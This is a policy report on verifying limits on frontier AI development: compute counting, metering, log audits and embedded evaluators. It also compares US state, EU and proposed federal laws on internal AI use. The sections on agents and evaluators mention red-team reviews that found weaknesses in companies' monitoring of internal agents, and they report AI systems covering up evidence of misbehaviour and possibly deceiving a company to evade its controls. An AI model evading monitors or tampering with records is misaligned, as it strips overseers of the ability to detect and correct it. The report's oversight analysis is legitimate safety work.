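The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, identifies compute as one of the most promising things to check. Frontier AI requires compute, and inspectors can count it. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms are much harder to track because they are easy to copy.

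Larger training runs are easier for outsiders to detect. With H100s at half speed, as in the earlier example, a run of 10^27 operations in 100 days needs about 230,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site needs more than 300 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or the local power company. A run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI treaty, needs about 230 chips and a third of a megawatt over the same 100 days. Those chips could fit in an ordinary commercial building, so outsiders might well miss a small breach of a strict cap.

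Inspectors could also compare the number of chips sold with the number they find, but they would have to tolerate some discrepancy because some of the missing chips would probably be broken or in transit. If a country has bought a million H100s and inspectors can locate 95% of them, the missing 50,000 could complete a run of about 2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, 200 times the treaty's limit.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes another check: developers notify a government or international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips confirms that they have done so before granting access. This wouldn't cover developers that own their data centres, and others could avoid it by renting chips in countries outside the system.

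### What belongs in the count

Even an honest company has to decide what to count as training compute. For example, it might use 8 × 10^25 operations to train a large model, 3 × 10^25 to generate data with that model, and 10^25 to train a smaller model on the data. The smaller model's total is 10^25 if only the last step counts, but 1.2 × 10^26 if all three steps do.

A rule that counts only the compute used in the last step of training encourages companies to do more of the work in earlier steps. Counting the compute used in every step creates other problems. If a large model helps to train ten smaller ones, the regulator must decide whether to count all of the large model's compute toward each of them or divide it among them. Counting safety tests toward a compute limit would leave less for training at companies that test more thoroughly. The regulator also needs a rule for counting calculations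 that use less precise numbers, since chips can do these faster.

A cap on total research compute avoids some of these questions, because it doesn't matter which model each experiment contributed to. But the regulator then has to separate research from everything else the company does with its chips.

### Distinguishing training from inference

When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips constantly exchange results because they are updating the same weights. In inference, smaller groups of chips can answer separate requests with little contact between groups. This difference affects power use and network traffic, so IFP suggests attaching meters to existing data centres to identify the type of job running, without any sensitive information leaving the site. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that such meters can't show what the chips are computing.

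Reinforcement learning makes the distinction less clear, because the model's attempts at tasks might look like heavy customer use on a meter. Meter readings also wouldn't show whether a coding agent was working for a customer or for the company's own researchers. Meters are therefore better suited to checking a ban on large pretraining runs than a limit on internal use.

Inspectors could learn more by re-running a random sample of jobs and comparing the results with what the company declared. If 1% of the jobs don't match their descriptions, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch, whether the site runs a million jobs or a billion. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a group building verification tools, suggests several claims that a company might prove, including that the model it uses for internal AI research has passed certain tests.

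Re-running a job shows what the chips computed, but not why. An approved model could write the same code for a customer's product or for a new training method. Inspectors also can't sample jobs from a site they don't know about.

### Checking a company's own logs

To check the workload logs that Larsen and Dean propose, an auditor could start by adding up the GPU-hours. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million GPU-hours available every two weeks. If its log accounts for 30 million and it reports 7% of its compute as idle, about 1.25 million hours are missing, which is about what 3,700 chips could do in the same period. The auditor could then look for an explanation in electricity bills and maintenance records.

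Finding mislabelled hours is harder. Dean and Larsen admit they can't define capability research crisply, but they think the exact definition isn't that important as long as companies can't get large capability gains from work labelled as something else. An auditor can then judge a project by its effects instead of the researchers' intentions, but those effects may become clear only months later, when a method from a "safety" experiment helps to train a better model. An auditor who can read the code and interview the researchers is much more likely to notice earlier.

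### Why the visible quantities can mislead

Public release is the easiest step to monitor. Anyone can note the date and test the model, and a company cannot easily sell a product to millions of people in secret. A rule requiring companies to wait 90 days between the end of training and release is harder to verify, because outsiders can see only the release date. Companies and regulators could also disagree about when training ended, or about whether giving a model to thousands of selected partners counts as a release.

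Release dates are useful for monitoring misuse, because most attackers have to wait for a release. They reveal much less about AI speeding up its own development. Someone who watched only Anthropic's releases and data centres could easily have missed the acceleration that METR found in the company's unreleased models and internal data.

Companies don't have to publish most of this information. IFP would like them to disclose how their internal models compare with their public ones, how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI, and how often people review AI's work. It favours voluntary disclosure of most of these figures, so companies with the most worrying numbers could keep them private.

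### Testing unreleased models

Outsiders can test a model that its company has not released. In a pilot exercise that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, this access included the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning they write before answering. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

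Such tests cover only the models that companies disclose, and the results go out of date when a better model arrives. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators also often have too little access, information and time to be rigorous.

Some recent chips have a feature called confidential computing, which could help outside evaluators test a company's model. The company and the evaluators agree on a testing program, then run it without the company seeing the questions or the evaluators seeing the model's weights. Both learn only the results. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that this is probably not secure against every attack a government could mount.

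Access to private records can also change what a reviewer concludes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But after seeing a private version of the report and other internal data, METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. A review that takes this long is useful for holding a company to account, but it is too slow to trigger a limit.

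### Checking what agents may do

An auditor can read an agent's permissions in the company's settings, but also needs to test whether they work. In a review published in March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A later review of OpenAI's monitoring, by METR and Redwood, took two people three weeks. Small teams can evidently find serious weaknesses quickly, which suggests that many more remain.

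A company can change its agents' permissions the day after an audit. Its records may show that a person approved an action, but not whether that person reviewed it first. Agents run by its customers are even harder to check because their settings and records are spread across many businesses.

Capable agents might also tamper with the records. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. Auditors would therefore need logs that the agents can't edit.

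### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could check many things that outsiders cannot see. For example, they could verify Anthropic's 14-day wait by comparing the date a model finished training with the date of the first capability research job that used it.

In September, Amodei promised that embedded evaluators would use their employee-like access to check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. He called this the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks.

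Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, and the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a company's money has a reason to avoid upsetting that company.

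The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is closer to Amodei's promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the neural network). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

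Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions.

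Anthropic restricts architecture details because evaluators may also work with its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share such details after an internal review if they really matter for an assessment. Evaluators who don't know how many weights a model has can't use the standard formula to calculate its training compute, but they could estimate it from chip-hours.

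METR's assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic was separate from this arrangement, but it gives some idea of what evaluators inside a company can achieve. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and it reached a conclusion that nobody could have established from public data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Because of Anthropic's redactions, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

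Evaluators with this much access could also become targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they got no sensitive information.

By mid-October, OpenAI had not presented a plan for its own embedded evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. An agreement between companies would need evaluators with similar access at every company. Otherwise, outsiders would mainly be able to verify the restraint of the most open company.

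### How long the technology needs

IFP thinks a government may already be able to enforce limits on companies in its own country by threatening legal action. Rival countries would need stronger proof. With today's technology, they would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres.

Better technology might let outsiders check a narrower limit, but IFP describes the field as at an early stage, with barely 50 people working on it worldwide, even by some optimistic counts. Most of the promising ideas don't have working prototypes yet. One is to let a trusted AI system inspect a rival's secrets and report only whether the rival broke the agreement. The system's memory would then be wiped. Both sides would first have to agree on an AI they trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* contains a first high-level design for a complete system,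 but the design needs more criticism on paper before anyone can test it in a laboratory.

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic experts think verification hardware good enough for use between countries could be in production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. The board expects sophisticated checks built into chips to take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's compute. Even on the optimistic estimate, a programme started in January 2027 would finish in early 2029, well into the period when the AI Futures Project's members expect AI to fully automate software engineering.

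To speed up work on verification devices, IFP proposes a consortium led jointly by CAISI and industry. It would coordinate test sites where researchers could build the devices, tamper with them and try to break them. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for this work might cost tens of millions, so IFP wants AI and cloud companies to donate hardware.

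Teams would also compete on small clusters, typically using less than a megawatt each. They would make mock agreements about how to use their chips, then win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated. This seems a good way to find weaknesses before a real agreement depends on the technology.

The consortium would then coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre to show that the separate devices work together on frontier AI jobs at a reasonable cost. IFP expects this to take several pilot projects, with intelligence agencies trying to defeat the checks, but it doesn't say when the data centre would be ready. Even a perfect one would reveal nothing about undeclared sites, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for those with satellite images, infrared sensors and chip sales records.

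The ratings in this table are judgements based on the sources in the last column.

| Limit | Visibility to outsiders | Ease of evasion | Intrusiveness of checks | Readiness | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on single training runs | High for the largest runs, low for small ones | Moderate: work can move outside the counted run | Moderate: meters and site inspections | Reporting is feasible now; secure hardware is at least two years away | UN Scientific Advisory Board, IFP |
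| Cap on total research compute | Low: chips are visible, but their use is not | Moderate with an auditor, easy without one: research can carry another label | High: auditors examine jobs and projects | Company logs could start soon; checks between rival countries are unproven | Dean and Larsen, IFP |
| Slower internal use | Very low: mostly company records | Easy without insiders, harder with embedded evaluators | Very high: employee-like access | Early: METR has this access at Anthropic | CNA, METR |
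| Slower public release | Very high for the release, low for the date training ended | Hard for a full release, easier through partner access | Low: mainly public information | Ready for fixed dates; waits after training need company records | IFP, CNA |
| Less autonomy and authority for agents | Very low: settings and action logs | Easy: permissions can change overnight | High: auditors need settings, logs and live tests | Early: short reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI | METR |

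## What current laws and company commitments cover

Inspectors can read a company's records only if a law or the company's own promises give them access. Current frontier AI laws mostly require companies to assess risks and disclose some of their findings. None of the laws and bills compared here limits how fast a company may develop, use or release AI.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 was the first US law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

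*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) treats training, release and internal use differently. A company doesn't need permission to start a training run above the threshold, but doing so makes it a frontier developer. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

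A large developer must publish a transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments, by the time it deploys a model. A company "deploys" a model when it gives a third party access for use. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count, so outside testers can try it before the report is published. But a release to selected partners can count. Project Glasswing partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, which looks more like use than evaluation. If the model was above the compute threshold, Anthropic probably had to publish a report in April even though the public couldn't use the model.

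For models used internally, the framework must explain how the company reviews risks before using one "extensively" and how it handles any that get around oversight. The company also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months.

SB 53 sets no limits on agents' autonomy or authority. It requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. *The Frontier Act*, a federal bill text from Representative Trahan's office, would count any loss of control of a frontier model.

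New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, imposes almost the same duties as SB 53 on release and internal use, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, but not companies' research.

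A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. This is the closest any of the state laws comes to a condition on training, but the statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and need not describe the model.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed version of the bill that preceded final enactment, would start the framework and annual audit requirements in January 2028. Auditors would see unredacted documents and could have no financial interest in the company beyond their fee. They would check whether the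 company had followed the law and its own framework, but not whether its models were safe.

Illinois has a slightly wider research exemption. Under its *Public Act 104-0538*, giving outsiders access to a model mainly so they can research it doesn't count as deploying it. A company could therefore let scientists study a model for months without having to publish a transparency report.

In each state, the attorney general enforces the main duties. California caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York and the engrossed Illinois bill cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that barely counts as large takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation would be less than a day's revenue.

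The compute threshold will also become a worse guide to capability. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But if algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, in two years a model trained with about 10^25 operations could match one of today's 10^26 models, and the laws would not cover it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

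### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. A code of practice, published that July, sets out how companies that sign it will comply. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explain how the Act could cover internal use, though these readings are untested. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use". One of its recitals (explanatory passages) also treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model used for real work inside a company usually needs tools and access to the company's infrastructure, so it would probably count as part of such a system.

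The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that a company using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. A second exemption covers research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper read this exemption as ending when internal use begins.

Companies that sign the code must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must also report serious incidents with models they never release. But they must provide a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when they place it on the market. If they later give the model more tools or more inference compute, they may have to update that report. Of these rules, only the code can directly impose a duty when an agent is given more authority. The European Commission is responsible for enforcing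 the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

### The proposed federal act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have to take part once it took steps to start such a training run, and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not release the system.

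The bill has no revenue threshold and no general exemption for research. Its fines, at least $1 million for each day of a violation, are much larger than the states'. The programme would collect evidence on deception and loss of control, then recommend permanent rules to Congress. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill's duties appear to be enforceable even for systems that never leave the company, because the daily fine applies to a company that refuses to take part as well as to one that releases a system illegally. Kwon and Casper disagree, writing that the bill has no way to enforce its duties for such systems. Detection is the harder problem, because the Department of Energy would need to know that a system existed before it could fine the company.

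| Rule | Capability development | Internal use | Release | Agents' autonomy and authority | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Risk assessment during development | Probably covered, but untested | Detailed model report | More tools can require an updated report | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Large developers need a framework | Review before "extensive" use, regular summaries | Transparency report | No separate duty | Attorney general |
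| New York RAISE Act | Framework, plus a filing | As in California | As in California | No separate duty | Attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Filing from 2027, framework from 2028 | Regular summaries, annual audit from 2028 | As in California | No separate duty | Attorney general |
| Proposed federal act | Take part in federal testing | Same duty continues | Banned for companies that refuse testing | No separate duty | Federal government |

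### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal bill as they stood in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. They read each text to see which internal systems it covered, when companies had to reassess them and what regulators would learn. Their comparison shows what companies might be able to avoid, but not whether any have done so.

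The first gap is unclear scope. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensive" internal use. Running a thousand copies of a model on AI research for a month would surely count, but it is much less clear whether 50 engineers testing it for a week would. *AI Behind Closed Doors* reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in 2025 and found that in most of them, "deploy" could be read to include internal use. The three state laws and the federal bill rule out that reading by limiting the word to outside access, though the state laws regulate internal use separately.

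The second gap is that companies can change internal models faster than the rules require them to reassess risk. A company might assess a model in January, then train it on internal code and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, but each change may have been too small to require a new disclosure under criteria the company wrote itself.

The third gap is that regulators depend on companies for information. California receives summaries of risk assessments without the underlying test results, and it cannot independently check those summaries. New York will know which large developers have filed, but not which models they use internally. Illinois's audits should narrow this gap once they begin, at least for companies' compliance with their own frameworks.

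Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as whether a company relies on it for important work. The alternative, a fixed trigger such as the total inference compute a model has used, is easier to verify but could miss a dangerous model that a few people use briefly. Kwon and Casper also suggest stopping a company's releases until it shows that its internal use complies. This might deter violations more than a small fine would, but it would widen the gap between the company's internal and public models while the stop lasted.

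### What companies could disclose about internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes more specific reports. It covers any model that does sensitive work inside an AI company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. Companies would disclose information in four areas:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research and coding, and what share of internal inference they use.
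- **Usage:** which tasks they do, whether they work without human direction for seconds or for days, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how staff respond to worrying behaviour.

Companies would report test scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first. This would help with the second gap, although companies would presumably still decide which updates were major. The figures on autonomy and human review could also show that people were losing control of the research before an accident revealed it.

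Disclosure could make the race worse, since rivals might feel they had to follow a company that revealed it had moved much of its compute to internal AI research. The proposal would therefore limit public reports to summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Withholding details makes sense for training methods, but a regulator would still have to decide when the public should learn that AI research is speeding up.

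### Promises that a law can make binding

A company's framework is partly voluntary, because the company chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards. But once a large developer publishes its framework under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a fine if the developer doesn't follow it. Rules that companies apply before internal use, such as OpenAI's alignment tests for Astra models or Anthropic's 14-day wait, could become enforceable this way, but only if the published framework includes them.

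The company can also change the framework without the state's approval, though it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that had pledged to pause could therefore drop the pledge before having to act on it. Anthropic dropped such a pledge from its own policy in February.

OpenAI has called for safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. This requirement would apply to capability development, which the state laws regulate least. If OpenAI put the requirement in its framework, California could fine it for continuing training without a safety case. But OpenAI would judge whether its own case was good enough, unless the framework gave that decision to someone else.

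The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. The accord promises external auditors, and state law could still matter if a company misled the public about their findings, because SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A federal executive order also addresses frontier models, but according to Crowell & Moring it sets up a voluntary regime and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much training compute brings a model within it.

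### Whether the laws encourage companies to keep models internal

An AI Futures Project writer worried about hidden progress lists the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act among measures that have delayed or could delay public release. If releasing a model brings extra duties, a company has a reason to keep it internal.

This incentive looks weak under the state laws. A company can publish its transparency report on the day of release, as part of the system card it would probably have written anyway. Even if the report delayed release by two weeks, the gap between internal and public models would grow by only about 0.6 points at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 15 points a year. The incentive may be stronger under EU law, because releasing a model requires a detailed report, while using it only internally might require just a general framework. This incentive would weaken if courts accepted that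 internal use can count as placing a model on the market.

The revenue threshold in the state laws is a bigger problem. A company that never sells access to its models may never earn $500 million a year, and would be exempt from the requirements for a framework and internal-use summaries. Safe Superintelligence could be one such company. The company that keeps its models most private might therefore have the fewest duties. The federal bill avoids this by covering every developer above the compute threshold.

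New York's law creates another incentive because it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A company could avoid the law for an internal model by doing the work elsewhere, but selling the model to New Yorkers would bring it under the law.

Legal liability for harm could have a larger effect than any of these reporting duties. The AI Futures Project writer fears that liability would discourage release but not internal use, since internal models don't harm outsiders directly. The attack on Hugging Face weakens that argument, because a company liable for such damage would also have a reason to control its internal agents.

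The argument that companies might respond to these incentives is much stronger than the evidence that they have. The AI Futures Project writer gives three examples of delay. Anthropic chose to delay Claude Mythos, and federal officials imposed the delays of Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, so none was a response to the EU AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. OpenAI's six-month delay of GPT-4 came before any of those laws existed.

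A better test would check whether the time between first internal use and release changed after each law took effect. California's regulators may be able to do this if companies include the dates in their quarterly summaries, but the state's public records law doesn't give outsiders access to those summaries.
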